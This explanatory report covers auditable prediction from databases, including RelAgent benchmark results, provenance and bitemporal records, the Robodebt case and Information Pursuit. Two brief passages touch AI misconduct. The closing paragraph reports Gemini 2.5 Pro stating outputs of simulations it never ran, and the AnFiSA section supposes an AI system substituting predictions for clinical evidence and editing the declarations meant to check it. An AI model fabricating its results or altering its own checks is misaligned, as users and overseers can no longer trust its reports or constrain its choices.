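On the 12 classification tasks in the first version of RelBench, RelAgent came second to KumoRFM-2 and slightly ahead of RelGNN, a graph network trained separately for each task. The table shows average AUC, multiplied by 100, from Huang and colleagues. The last column gives the averages recalculated without the two Formula 1 racing tasks.

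| Method | Use of the database | All 12 tasks | Without Formula 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KumoRFM-2 | Absorbs it | 79.60 | 77.84 |
| RelAgent | Queries it | 78.38 | 77.70 |
| RelGNN | Absorbs it | 78.06 | 77.57 |
| Data scientist's features with boosted trees | Queries it | 75.62 | 75.53 |
| Deep feature synthesis with a tabular foundation model | Queries it | 75.55 | 75.60 |

The last column matters because KumoRFM-2 had an advantage on the Formula 1 tasks. RelBench freezes each database at a fixed date, but Hayler and colleagues found that KumoRFM-2 used data up to the date of each test case. The two dates differ only for Formula 1, where the test cases span several years. KumoRFM-2 scored more than ten points lower on both Formula 1 tasks when it had to follow RelBench's rule. Without those tasks, its lead over RelAgent shrinks from 1.22 points to 0.14.

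Even the corrected comparison is too rough to rank the top three methods, which are best treated as tied. Neither KumoRFM-2 nor RelGNN comes with an account of how its developers tuned it for each task. RelBench's maintainers also corrected the labels for one task in early 2026, which lowered scores on it by two to six points, but Huang and colleagues' comparison still includes at least one score from before the correction. RelAgent's results also vary, with a standard deviation of 6.89 points across the five searches on one of the Formula 1 tasks.

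RelAgent did better on two other benchmarks, where it came first on every classification task. It averaged 87.32 on the second version of RelBench, against 85.91 for KumoRFM-2, and 81.38 on 4DBInfer, against 79.96. On the nine tasks in the first version of RelBench that involve predicting a number, its average error was slightly lower than KumoRFM-2's.

These results weaken the claim that developers must absorb a database to predict well from it. They also address the complaint about slow manual work, since one search took 35 minutes on average and cost about $1.57 under favourable assumptions about caching. Much simpler methods sometimes do well too. When Hayler and colleagues reran several systems under the same rules, a baseline that used no model and predicted each person's or item's typical past outcome beat RelGNN on 4 of 21 tasks.

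### What does the accuracy depend on?

Huang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of RelAgent and repeated the 12 classification tasks. These are some of the results:

| Version | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Full system | 78.38 |
| Always uses TabPFN-2.5, a tabular foundation model, as the final model | 78.13 |
| Agent can't query the record of earlier trials | 75.78 |
| Anonymised names and task descriptions | 74.44 |
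| Smaller language model (Qwen3-32B) | 70.13 |
| Hand-readable rules instead of a fitted model | 69.92 |
| No validation feedback | 66.86 |

Feedback made the biggest difference. An agent that had to write its final program without testing anything did almost nine points worse than the data scientist.

In the anonymised version, synthetic identifiers replaced the names of datasets, tables and columns, and the agent fell back on generic counts and averages. Its score dropped by 12.9 and 7.5 points on the two Formula 1 tasks and by 9.7 on predicting clinical trial outcomes, but didn't change on predicting which customers of the clothing chain H&M would stop buying. Meaningful names probably let the agent apply general knowledge of a subject, but they may also let it recall these particular datasets, which are public. The experiment can't separate these effects, and only general knowledge would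 help a lender whose records are private.

A separate test on three tasks restricted the SQL that the agent could write. Removing time-based features, such as days since the last purchase, lowered performance by 2.7 to 8.9 points, far more than limiting the agent to directly linked tables or banning conditional counts like the one in the lender's query.

### Is "intrinsically interpretable" the right description?

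Huang and colleagues call RelAgent's predictions "intrinsically interpretable", or readable by design. They published the full record of one search, so readers can check the claim against a real program. The task in that search was to predict whether a user of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, would vote, post or comment in the next three months.

The chosen program's seven queries produce 45 features. They cover how recently the user was active, how much they have posted, their comments and votes, the badges they have earned, and basic facts such as the age of the account. Most are easy to understand, and the most influential group includes the number of days since the user's last post, comment or vote. A few take more thought, such as ratios that compare how fast a user earned badges over a short and a long period.

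The model becomes hard to read after the queries, when the 45 features go into an XGBoost ensemble of 500 trees, each up to six tests deep. Each tree can contain 63 tests, so the whole model can have up to 31,500. A single prediction adds up the results of 500 paths and can involve 3,000 tests. Nobody can work through that by hand or say in advance how one more comment from a user would change the prediction. Huang and colleagues use average SHAP values to show which features matter, but this is a post-hoc method with the weaknesses described earlier.

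In Lipton's terms, the inputs are meaningful but the model isn't simulatable. The paper's comparison of methods rates the interpretability of ordinary table-based models as "feature-level" and that of RelAgent as "intrinsic". Since RelAgent's last step is an ordinary table-based model, "intrinsic" looks too strong, and "feature-level" describes both better.

An experiment on artificial graphs shows that feature-level readability is still valuable. The agent had to identify points that lie on a triangle of one-way links. A lender might look for the same pattern to catch fraud, with account A paying B, B paying C and C paying A. The task is easy until some points link to themselves, because a naive query can then follow one self-link three times and count it as a triangle. When every point had a self-link, only one of three searches found the correct query, on its 14th trial. The other two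 never excluded self-links and relied on inflated counts. An auditor who reads those queries can see the missing condition and add it. A standard graph network can't express the triangle pattern and has no query for an auditor to check.

The obvious way to make the whole predictor readable is to keep the queries and replace the ensemble with rules a person can read. The version that did this scored 8.5 points lower on average. The loss was 16.3 points for clinical trials but only 1.5 for the Stack Exchange task, where the rules scored 88.91 and the ensemble 90.41. A developer could have had readable logic on that task with little loss in score.

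For the other tasks, the experiment probably overstates how much worse a readable model predicts. The agent wrote these rules itself in Python, and no algorithm fitted them to the data. Huang and colleagues didn't test an additive model or an optimal small tree on the same features, and neither was among the seven model types the agent could choose from. Good additive models often come within a point or two of boosted trees on ordinary tables, so one might do nearly as well on a table built by SQL queries. A lender whose predictor used seven queries and a modest number of fitted curves could reasonably call it readable by design.

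Readable features don't help much if there are too many of them. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025), a language model writes features as short Python functions for chess positions, images and text. One of the paper's two methods, D-ID3, grows a decision tree and has the language model propose new features whenever a group of cases needs splitting. To separate handwritten 5s from 8s, for example, the model wrote a function that counts the loose ends of pen strokes, because an 8 has few. A random forest of 500 trees, each up to 50 questions deep, then makes predictions from as many as 1,000 such features.

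These models, called LeaPR, can be accurate. In detecting AI-written text, the best one scored 98.8 on a measure that combines precision and recall, close to the 99.0 of a specialised detector. In chess, the best one picked the same move as a leading engine 33.5% of the time. A neural network trained on 250 times as many positions did so 30.3% of the time, but the same type of network reached 58.5% with ten times that much data.

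Poesia and Sampaio describe LeaPR models as interpretable, and each function may well be. But a single chess model can use up to 50,000 lines of generated code. At ten seconds per line, a reviewer would need about 139 hours to read the code, and would still have to examine the forest.

Poesia and Sampaio also use SHAP, a post-hoc method, to explain individual predictions. When one of their models mistook a land bird for a water bird, the descriptions of two of its three most influential features mentioned vegetation. This suggested that the model was relying on the background instead of the bird. The SHAP result was useful because the features had meaningful descriptions. Those descriptions come from the language model that wrote the code, so a careful auditor would check that they match what the functions do.

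### Auditing the search

An auditor may also need to know why a predictor uses these queries and not others, which for RelAgent depends on the search. In the Stack Exchange run, the agent took 45 turns and ran 30 validation trials, two of which failed. It tried 178 different feature columns before settling on 45.

The program with the best validation score may owe part of that score to luck. Suppose 28 programs are equally good, and chance moves each one's score up or down independently with a standard deviation of one point. The best of them will look about two points better than it really is. Real trials resemble each other, which reduces the effect, but RelAgent also picks the best of five searches, which increases it. The agent can also look up the true outcome of each validation case, so a high validation score is weak evidence that a program works.

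The remedy is a final test on cases that played no part in the search. The chosen program for the Stack Exchange task did about as well in the test (90.41) as in validation (90.33). Its validation set had more than 85,000 cases, so the validation score was unlikely to owe much to luck. Scores fell on two other tasks, from 96.24 to 89.45 for predicting upvotes and from 90.27 to 84.70 for predicting which beers would stop receiving ratings. Overfitting could explain these drops, but so could changes over time, since the test cases are later. The paper's discussion of the problem is little help, because it names two tasks in which validation scores exceed test scores, but its table of results shows the reverse for both.

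A query might also use information from after the moment of prediction. RelAgent's instructions tell the agent to filter every dated table by time, but the automatic check that Huang and colleagues describe confirms only that a query returns its results for the right rows, not that it has the right time filter. An auditor should therefore read every query for this, which is feasible with seven queries. Some will be slow to read, because 44% of the queries across all the chosen programs join two or more additional tables, and one joins nine.

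The record of the search can also reveal problems that the finished program doesn't show. Early in the Stack Exchange run, the agent found that some of its counts of upvotes, downvotes and accepted answers were the same for every user. It replaced them with the number of different posts a user had voted on, and the score rose. The repair was sensible, but real users don't all vote alike, so an auditor would want to know whether the original query or the data was at fault.

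Later, the agent kept the same four core queries but switched from LightGBM to XGBoost, a similar program for building boosted trees. The validation score rose from about 78.8 to 89.9. Something other than the choice of program was probably lowering the earlier scores, because 11 points is a large gap for such similar methods and a version of RelAgent restricted to LightGBM scored 90.23 on the same task. The agent may have rejected good features as a result.

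*ReFuGe* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a more rigid search, which leaves a simpler record. It divides the work among three agents. The first selects relevant tables and columns, the second proposes features, and the third discards those that seem unpromising. The software then adds each remaining feature to the table, trains a model, and keeps the feature only if the validation score improves. After each round, it reports the effects to the agents in plain language, for instance that the AUC rose from 65.06 to 66.30 with the addition of a feature measuring how varied a user's ad views were. The search stops when a round adds no features, which happens after 2.4 rounds on average.

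An auditor can therefore look up a measured reason for every feature in the final table, although the size of each effect depends on which features were already there. The agents' judgement matters as well as the tests. When Kim and colleagues replaced the third agent's choices with random ones, average AUC fell from 75.30 to 70.56. RelAgent averages 77.97 on the same 11 tasks and scores higher on ten of them. It has more freedom to revise its queries and also chooses the final model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the simpler record reduces accuracy.

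Neither kind of record makes a search repeatable, because GPT-5.2 chooses its words partly at random. Running RelAgent again would probably produce a different program. The accuracy probably varies less than the queries do. When Huang and colleagues repeated the whole best-of-five procedure three times on four tasks, the standard deviation of the results was less than a quarter of a point. As with a large Rashomon set, a lender doesn't have to accept the highest-scoring program.

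The choice matters because, as Huang and colleagues warn, an automated search may find features that stand in for sensitive attributes. The lender's staff can read the queries, remove any they couldn't justify to an applicant, and measure how much the score drops. In the Stack Exchange run, the predictor scored about 89.9 in validation with only the four core queries and 90.3 with the other three added. A lender might well accept a score 0.4 points lower to have three fewer queries to justify.

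## What must be recorded so that a decision based on queried data can be checked later?

Even with a short rule and a few justified queries, an auditor can't check a decision if the data have changed since it was made. Suppose customer 4471 again applies for a loan on 1 March 2026. On 3 March, the lender's query finds two missed payments and the lender refuses the loan, even though the credit agency returned a score of 640. On 10 March, a clerk discovers that the customer paid the December instalment on time but the lender credited the money to another loan. The clerk fills in the missing payment date. In April, an auditor runs the same SQL and finds only one missed payment, which, with a score of 640, leads the rule to accept the applicant.

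If the ledger holds only the corrected row, the auditor can't tell whether the lender acted on a bookkeeping error, a loan officer ignored the rule, or the software passed on the wrong number. The customer should get a new decision in all three cases, but the lender would have to fix a different problem in each.

### Two dates for every fact

The standard remedy is to store two kinds of time: when a fact held in the world, and when the database recorded it. Database specialists call these valid time and transaction time, and they call a table with both "bitemporal". The clerk's correction then closes the old row and adds a new one instead of overwriting it:

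| Instalment due | Paid on | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | no payment | 2 December 2025 | 10 March 2026 |
| 1 December 2025 | 1 December 2025 | 10 March 2026 | still current |
| 1 February 2026 | no payment | 2 February 2026 | still current |

The auditor adds two conditions to the query. Rows that are still current carry an end date far in the future.

```sql
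  AND instalments.recorded_from  <= '2026-03-03'
  AND instalments.recorded_until >  '2026-03-03'
```

With these dates, the query counts the first and third rows and returns 2. With 1 April in place of 3 March, it counts only the third row and returns 1. The auditor can conclude that the refusal followed the rule given what the ledger showed at the time, but was wrong given what the lender knows now.

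Neither date can replace the other. If the customer pays the February instalment in April, the payment date is enough to recover the position in March, as long as the query counts instalments unpaid on 1 March, not those unpaid today. But a payment date can't show that a row was corrected, because the corrected row looks as if the December payment had been there all along.

### Snapshots, versions and logged values

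A snapshot is a simpler alternative. The lender copies its tables every midnight, and the auditor runs the query on the last copy made before the decision. The copy misses any changes made between midnight and the decision, and copying a whole database every night takes a lot of storage. Snapshots also work only for data the lender controls. The lender can't copy the credit agency's files, so its only evidence of the 640 is its own record of the agency's reply.

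For each decision, the lender should therefore log:

- the exact time and the value of every feature, with a mark on any value that the software filled in
- the version of the rule and of each query
- the details it sent to each outside source and the full reply, including any version number for the score

The recorded version of a query has to cover its text and the definitions it depends on, such as views (saved queries). Suppose `loans` is a view that leaves out closed loans. If someone edits it to include them, the count of missed payments can rise even though nobody has changed the SQL that counts missed payments.

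Only the logged value, *m* = 2, shows what the predictor received, and an auditor can use it to confirm that the rule led to a refusal. To check that 2 was the right count, the auditor needs the stored history, which shows what the query should have returned on 3 March. If the two disagree, the software may have used an old saved result instead of running the query.

### Which rows produced the result?

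Provenance identifies the instalments used to compute the number 2, which the number alone does not. Its simplest useful form is why-provenance, which *Query By Provenance* (2016) describes as a set of sets. Each inner set contains the source rows used in one way of deriving the result.

The customer's loan row is *l*, and the rows for the missed December and February instalments are *d* and *f*. A query that checks whether the customer has missed any instalment can succeed using *l* with either *d* or *f*, so its why-provenance is {{*l*, *d*}, {*l*, *f*}}. Lineage, a less detailed record that *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) defines alongside why-provenance, merges these sets into {*l*, *d*, *f*}. An auditor with only the lineage couldn't tell that either instalment would have been enough on its own.

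In 2007, Todd Green, Gregory Karvounarakis and Val Tannen showed that many such records are versions of one calculation. It uses a semiring, which is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow familiar laws but need not allow subtraction. *Fagin's Theorem for Semiring Turing Machines* (2025) gives the rule: multiply the labels of the rows used together in one derivation, then add up the derivations. For customer 4471 this gives

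*l* · *d* + *l* · *f*

An auditor can answer different questions by changing what the labels and the two operations mean. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) lists several quantities that can be tracked this way, including the number of derivations, confidence in the result, cost and security clearance. The confidence levels below are invented.

| Question | Labels | "+" means | "·" means | Answer |
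|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many missed instalments did the ledger show on 3 March? | all 1 | add | multiply | 2 |
| How many after the correction? | *d* = 0, others 1 | add | multiply | 1 |
| After the correction, is there any missed instalment? | *d* false, others true | or | and | yes |
| How strong is the best evidence of a missed instalment? | *l* = 1, *d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.9 | take the larger | multiply | 0.9 |

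Provenance can also expose a bad query. Suppose a developer extends the lender's query to look up phone numbers, and a customer with two numbers, *p* and *q*, has missed only the December instalment. The database now matches that instalment once to each number and returns a count of 2. The count looks normal, but its provenance is *l* · *d* · *p* + *l* · *d* · *q*, so a reader can see that the query counted the same instalment twice.

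The semiring method has mostly been limited to queries without negation, according to *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games*. This matters to the lender because it accepts people when the ledger shows no missed instalments. A count of zero leaves no rows to check, so a customer who paid every instalment looks the same as one whose instalment records never loaded. Researchers are still extending the method. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) covers filters on grouped rows, such as "at least two missed instalments", using a kind of subtraction that stops at zero.

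Provenance also can't show whether a row is true. Until 10 March, the false December row looked like any other.

### Training data and live data

The same two dates matter when the lender trains a predictor. If a past borrower applied in June 2024 and missed an instalment that October, point-in-time correctness rules out using the missed instalment as a feature of the June application. The missed instalment is part of what the model is supposed to predict.

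Filtering records by date, as Huang and colleagues require, works only if the database holds the date each record became available. Suppose a court judgment against an applicant is dated 27 February and reaches the lender on 4 March. Filtering by the date of the judgment would include it in the training data for an application decided on 3 March, although the live system couldn't have used it. The model then learns to rely on information that arrives too late, and it will do worse in use than in testing.

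Corrections cause a subtler version of this problem. A training table built in April would show one missed payment for customer 4471, though the live predictor received two. A few such differences may only add noise. But if staff mainly recheck the files of borrowers who default, most corrected files will belong to defaulters, and a model could learn to treat traces of the corrections as a sign of default.

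Training and live data can also differ because two teams wrote separate code for the same feature. The SQL for the training data might count back 12 calendar months while the live service counts back 360 days, or one might leave a missing credit score blank while the other fills in a zero. The lender can avoid most of these differences by using the same code for both, or by training on the feature values it logged at the time of each decision. It can also recompute a sample of logged values from the stored history every week and investigate any that don't match.

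### When a source changes without notice

A source can change without causing an error in any query. If the credit agency recalibrates its score so that people who used to get 620 now get 590, the lender will start refusing them, even though its rule, its SQL and its applicants have not changed. A column might also switch from dollars to cents, or a bank might start reporting the day a payment clears instead of the day the customer sent it.

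The lender can watch for changes to a data source by tracking each feature's average, spread and share of missing values. A sudden shift doesn't prove that the source changed, because a recession would also lower credit scores. To tell which happened, the lender can repeat a query whose answer should never change, such as the number of instalments due in 2023. For a bought score, it can ask the agency to run the old and new versions on the same archived applications. A contract can also require advance notice of changes and a version number on every score, which is much easier than working out afterwards what happened.

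### The cost to privacy

The lender must keep more personal data for longer to maintain these records. A bitemporal ledger preserves the false record of customer 4471's missed payment, and a log of refusals holds details about people who never became customers. The data could leak, or staff could use it for another purpose. Data protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR also limit how long organisations may keep personal data.

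The lender can limit the harm by keeping only the rows in each decision's provenance, restricting who can see superseded rows, and deleting everything once the time for challenging a decision has passed. However, nobody can use this narrower record to find rows that the query should have counted but didn't. Storing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, doesn't remove the need to keep the record, because the record itself is needed to check that nobody has altered it.

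### Checking what kind of evidence a rule uses

Even with complete records, a rule can rely on the wrong kind of data. Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, describe a way to check for this before anyone uses the rule. Their software, AnFiSA, helps geneticists find the few variants (differences in a person's DNA) that might explain a disease. It contains a dictionary that classifies more than 100 variables by four properties:

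- purpose, such as evidence about disease or the technical quality of the data
- field of knowledge, such as population genetics
- scale, such as a single variant or a whole gene
- method, such as observation in patients or computer prediction

Whoever writes a rule also declares what kinds of evidence it should use, in statements called meta-predicates. The software accepts the rule if, for every declaration, at least one variable in the rule has the declared property. In one example, the declared evidence is human genetics about a single variant, but the rule tests pLI, a score for how badly a gene tolerates damage. The dictionary lists pLI as population genetics at the scale of a gene, so neither declaration is met and the software rejects the rule. The check would also stop an AI system from replacing clinical reports with computer predictions to gain accuracy, unless the system could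 edit the declarations too.

AnFiSA also records, for every variant, which conditions it tested, the values involved and the step that settled the outcome. Bouzinier and colleagues ran a published protocol on 5,628,753 variants from a public benchmark, and it selected 55. They show the trace for one of these, condensed from a 21-step rule. The first 13 checks, including whether the variant was common in the population and whether trusted laboratories had called it benign, did not settle the outcome. The 14th selected the variant because of its inheritance pattern.

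The check is lenient, because a rule passes if just one of its variables matches the declaration. A lender could declare "repayment history" for a rule that refuses anyone with two missed payments or an address in certain postcodes, and the rule would pass because missed payments match. Bouzinier and colleagues chose this design because a stricter one would reject too many legitimate rules, and they have not yet built declarations that ban particular variables. The system also doesn't handle time, so it wouldn't distinguish 3 March from 10 March. They call the system a proof of concept and say that trials still have to measure whether it reduces errors.

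The labels also need checking. The paper lists the method behind one variable, the frequency of a variant in a population database, as "Statistical Genetics Evidence" in one place and "Experimental, Other" in another. It also rewrites a small decision tree as an ordered list of rules and presents the two as the same logic, but they can disagree. The tree excludes a variant that disables a gene if the gene tolerates damage and no clinical source lists the variant as harmful. For the same variant, the list moves on to a later rule, which includes it if a prediction score is above 0.7. This may rarely matter, because the later rule is meant for a different type of variant. Still, both versions could pass every evidence check, so finding the difference would require testing whether they make the same decisions.

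### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, shows what can happen when a simple rule receives bad inputs. It began with pilots in 2015 and ran in various forms until 2019. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and higher earnings meant a lower benefit. Anyone who had earned more in a fortnight than they reported might have to repay some of the benefit.

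The welfare department didn't know what people had earned each fortnight, so it used annual figures that employers had sent to the tax office. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the system divided a person's annual income evenly across fortnights and compared the average with what they had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to prove they hadn't under-reported. Anyone who failed to do so got a demand for repayment.

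Suppose someone earned $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost their job and earned nothing in the next 13. They claimed benefits only while out of work and truthfully reported no income, so they owed nothing. But averaging their $13,000 annual income over 26 fortnights made it look as if they earned $500 in each one. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of 0.5 × (500 − 150) = $175 for each fortnight on benefits, or $2,275 in total.

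Such cases were easy to foresee. Many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, in The Conversation, adds that averaging is especially unsuitable for students because the tax year doesn't match the academic year. The department's own guidelines warned that averaging over 12 months would give the wrong result for someone who had worked only part of the year. They allowed it only after staff had tried every other way to find the actual income.

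Robodebt made this last resort the default. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year and could require employers to provide payroll records. The new system was meant to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17 and left people to find their own evidence, sometimes from more than five years earlier. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), notes that the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. In the pilots, only about 40% of people got in touch with the department. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

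An official review that year shows how an audit can approve a system like this. Glenn (2017) wrote *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* as Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government. After examining the system's business rules, Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. The rules could calculate a debt correctly from real fortnightly earnings. But for the person in the example, the department had one annual total and assumed the 26 fortnightly figures.

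An audit of the rule alone would have missed that assumption. Rerunning the calculation wouldn't have exposed it, because the same annual total always produces the same debt. Limiting the average to the period of employment wouldn't have solved the problem either, because, as Glenn describes, an employer might report a student who worked for two weeks in each holiday as employed continuously from the first holiday to the last.

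Glenn's review looked beyond the rules. It warned that averaging could overstate debts, found that the department had never estimated how often this happened, and suggested testing a large sample. In five of its case studies, debts totalling $16,211 fell to $1,210 after people supplied better information or staff reassessed them. Because these cases came from complaints, they can't show how common the errors were, but they do show how large an error could be. Glenn treated the problem mainly as incomplete information, and most of the recommendations concerned clearer letters and more help finding evidence. Ministers then cited the review as proof that the scheme was lawful.

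The review's method was only one reason it failed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. In 2014, government lawyers had raised concerns that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law, which bases benefits on actual fortnightly income. In November 2019, the government stopped relying on averages alone, and the Federal Court declared that an average couldn't by itself establish a debt. According to the Royal Commission's overview, the government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion.

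A label on each fortnightly figure, such as "payslip" or "annual total divided by 26", would have made the assumption visible in every case. A check like AnFiSA's could then have rejected a rule declared to use actual fortnightly income but given an average, if someone had labelled the average honestly. Comparing a random sample of debts with payroll records would have been better still, because it doesn't depend on labels.

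The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended opening the business rules and algorithms of automated government decisions to independent experts. Its recommendations about data may matter just as much, because Glenn had already examined the rules. Under these recommendations, agencies would document every step of their data-matching programmes and record the assumptions and data sources behind measures like Robodebt.

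## Can a model choose its next query for each case and stay readable?

The lender's predictor has so far run the same queries for every applicant, even though two missed payments make the credit score irrelevant. A predictor could instead choose each query based on the previous answers, as a player does in twenty questions.

A decision tree chooses its next query for each case, but the training algorithm writes out every path in advance. An auditor can therefore look up what the lender would have asked an applicant who had given different answers. But the tree can become very large. With 20 yes-or-no questions on every path, it would have 1,048,576 leaves. Each split also divides the training data, so the deepest questions would be chosen using very few past loans.

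The alternative is to work out only the path the current case needs. *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) does this with Information Pursuit, an algorithm that Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced in 1996.

### How Information Pursuit works

1. People define a set of queries, *Q*, each with a plain meaning, such as "does the bird have a yellow belly?". The set should be sufficient, meaning that the answers to all of its queries contain everything in the input that helps to predict the outcome.
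2. The algorithm estimates how much each query would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, given the answers so far, and asks the one with the largest expected reduction.
3. It uses the answer to update the probability of each outcome.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until one outcome is probable enough, for example 99%, or until no remaining query would reduce the uncertainty much.

In symbols, the next query is the *q* in *Q* with the highest value of

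*I*(*q*(*X*); *Y* | *h*) = *H*(*Y* | *h*) − average of *H*(*Y* | *h*, answer to *q*)

Here *X* is the case, *q*(*X*) is the answer, *Y* is the outcome, and *h* is the history of questions and answers so far. *I* is mutual information, and *H* is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that greedy tree-building algorithms use. In the average, each possible answer is weighted by its probability. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy.

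Information Pursuit is greedy too, because it picks the best next question without planning ahead. Finding the strategy that needs the fewest questions on average is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for large sets. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that the greedy strategy needs, on average, at most one more question than the best strategy if *Q* contains every yes-or-no question about the outcome. Most questions in such a set would be unreadable, and they don't show how close the greedy strategy comes to the best one for a set that people would write.

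### A worked example

Suppose half of all applicants like this one default. Query A correctly predicts whether an applicant will default 90% of the time, and query B does so 70% of the time, both for applicants who default and for those who don't. The lender starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Query A would reduce it by 0.53 bits, to 0.47, and query B by only 0.12 bits, to 0.88, so the algorithm chooses A first.

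If A points to default, the odds of default rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 0.90. B is now expected to add only 0.04 bits of information, but a lender that requires 95% certainty still has to ask it. If B also points to default, and the two answers are independent given the outcome, the odds rise by a factor of 7/3 to 21:1, a probability of about 0.95, and the algorithm stops.

If B had given the opposite result, the probability of default would have fallen to 0.79. A lender that refuses anyone more likely than not to default would still have refused this applicant, so B could not have changed the decision. Choosing queries by mutual information favors those expected to reduce uncertainty, even when they cannot change the decision.

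The 0.95 also assumes that A and B are independent. If both rely on the same credit file, one wrong entry could make both wrong, and 0.95 would be too high. Earlier versions of Information Pursuit assumed independence. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns which answers tend to occur together, and estimate the probabilities by drawing random samples from it. Anyone can still read the questions and answers, but the probabilities now come from a neural network.

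### How accurate and how short are the records?

In the original experiments, each query on an image of a digit or an item of clothing revealed a patch of three by three pixels. For bird images, each query was about a feature such as beak shape. For news stories, each query checked whether a particular word appeared in the headline or the short description below it. The table includes four of the five tasks.

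| | Digits | Clothes | Bird species | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries available | 676 | 676 | 312 | 1,000 |
| Average number asked | 5.2 | 14.5 | 14.7 | 199.3 |
| Accuracy of Information Pursuit | 96.8% | 85.6% | 76.7% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy of a conventional decision tree | 90.2% | 80.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy of a black box given all the answers | 99.2% | 88.4% | 76.3% | 71.5% |
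| Accuracy of the best black box | 99.8% | 96.7% | 82.7% | 86.5% |

The last two rows show how much accuracy the model loses by relying on readable queries. For news, it loses 15 points because a list of words leaves out their order, and another 0.3 points because it stops before asking every query. For digits, stopping early accounts for most of the loss.

Readers can easily follow a record of five patches but will have trouble with one of 199 questions, especially when nearly all the answers are "no". In the paper's news example, the algorithm asked 125 questions, and the figure summarizes them by showing only the 20 that changed the probabilities most.

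Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the full record a complete explanation because the prediction depends on nothing else. This is an advantage over LIME and SHAP, but the record covers only the inputs. It might show that a yellow belly and a plain throat left four likely species without showing how the network arrived at those four. In the bird task, another network answers the questions from the photograph, so the record can contain wrong answers.

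### Replacing the calculation with a trained network

Estimating the information in every query is slow, taking about 47 seconds per question on the digits. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cut this to 0.11 seconds by training two networks, a querier and a classifier. During training, the software reveals a random selection of answers about a past case. The querier picks one more query, and the classifier predicts the outcome from the revealed answers and the new one. The software then adjusts both networks to improve the prediction.

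The paper proves that a perfect querier would always pick the query with the most mutual information, but a trained one only approximates this. The approximation seems good when there is plenty of data. On simulated patients with 200 possible diseases, the method was right 68.1% of the time after 20 questions, compared with 55.6% for an earlier method that estimated the information explicitly. On two datasets with only about 500 training cases each, it did slightly worse than the earlier method.

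The gain in speed makes the choice of query harder to audit. With the original method, an auditor can see that query A scored 0.53 bits of information and query B scored 0.12. The querier also gives each query a score, but that score isn't an amount of information, and nobody can trace how the network produced it.

### Language models that ask the questions

Language models can do any of these tasks. In *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023), GPT-3 wrote the queries and CLIP, a network that matches images with text, answered them. In *IP-CRR* (2025), Ge, Chan and colleagues extracted 520 queries from chest radiology reports and had a language model answer each one "yes", "no" or "unknown" for a new report. Two small networks then chose the queries and made the diagnosis.

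On all six findings tested, the method did better than a concept bottleneck model but worse than a fully fine-tuned black box. It trailed the black box in average precision, where 1 is perfect, by only 0.01 for lung opacity but by 0.41 for calcification of the aorta. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to the black box's more complex design. A query set that lacked the right question about the aorta would also produce a gap for calcification.

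Some systems also use a language model's probabilities to choose queries. In a game of twenty questions, *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) has a model list possible solutions, discard those that conflict with earlier answers, and propose several questions. The software then calculates each question's mutual information in an equivalent way, as the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the solution were known. In an illustrative game about famous people, "European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. "Thrash metal or death metal?" scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because the answer would be hard to guess even if the person were known.

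With GPT-4o, this method identified 93 of 100 animals, compared with 45 when the model asked whatever it judged informative. It identified 25 when the software didn't discard conflicting solutions. An auditor could read the list of solutions and the table of scores, but the scores are only as accurate as the language model's probabilities.

Those probabilities can be poor. Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, found that a small model's estimated uncertainty barely fell as answers came in. They replaced that estimate with the size of a prediction set, a list of outcomes long enough to contain the right one in, say, 90% of past cases. When answers could be full sentences, accuracy in the game Twenty Questions rose from 65% to 83%.

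The medical experiment has a subtler problem, which is that the set of available queries itself leaks information. The software made a separate set for each patient by turning the facts in that patient's notes into questions. A question about serum ferritin (a measure of stored iron) could therefore appear only if the notes mentioned it, so its presence hints at what a doctor suspected. Using a fixed set of queries for all patients would avoid this leak.

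Newer models handle probabilities much better if they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models answering immediately broke the rules of probability when updating on evidence, while reasoning models came close to the exact answer on simple problems. On harder problems that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run. When it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right probabilities. An auditor can also rerun that code.

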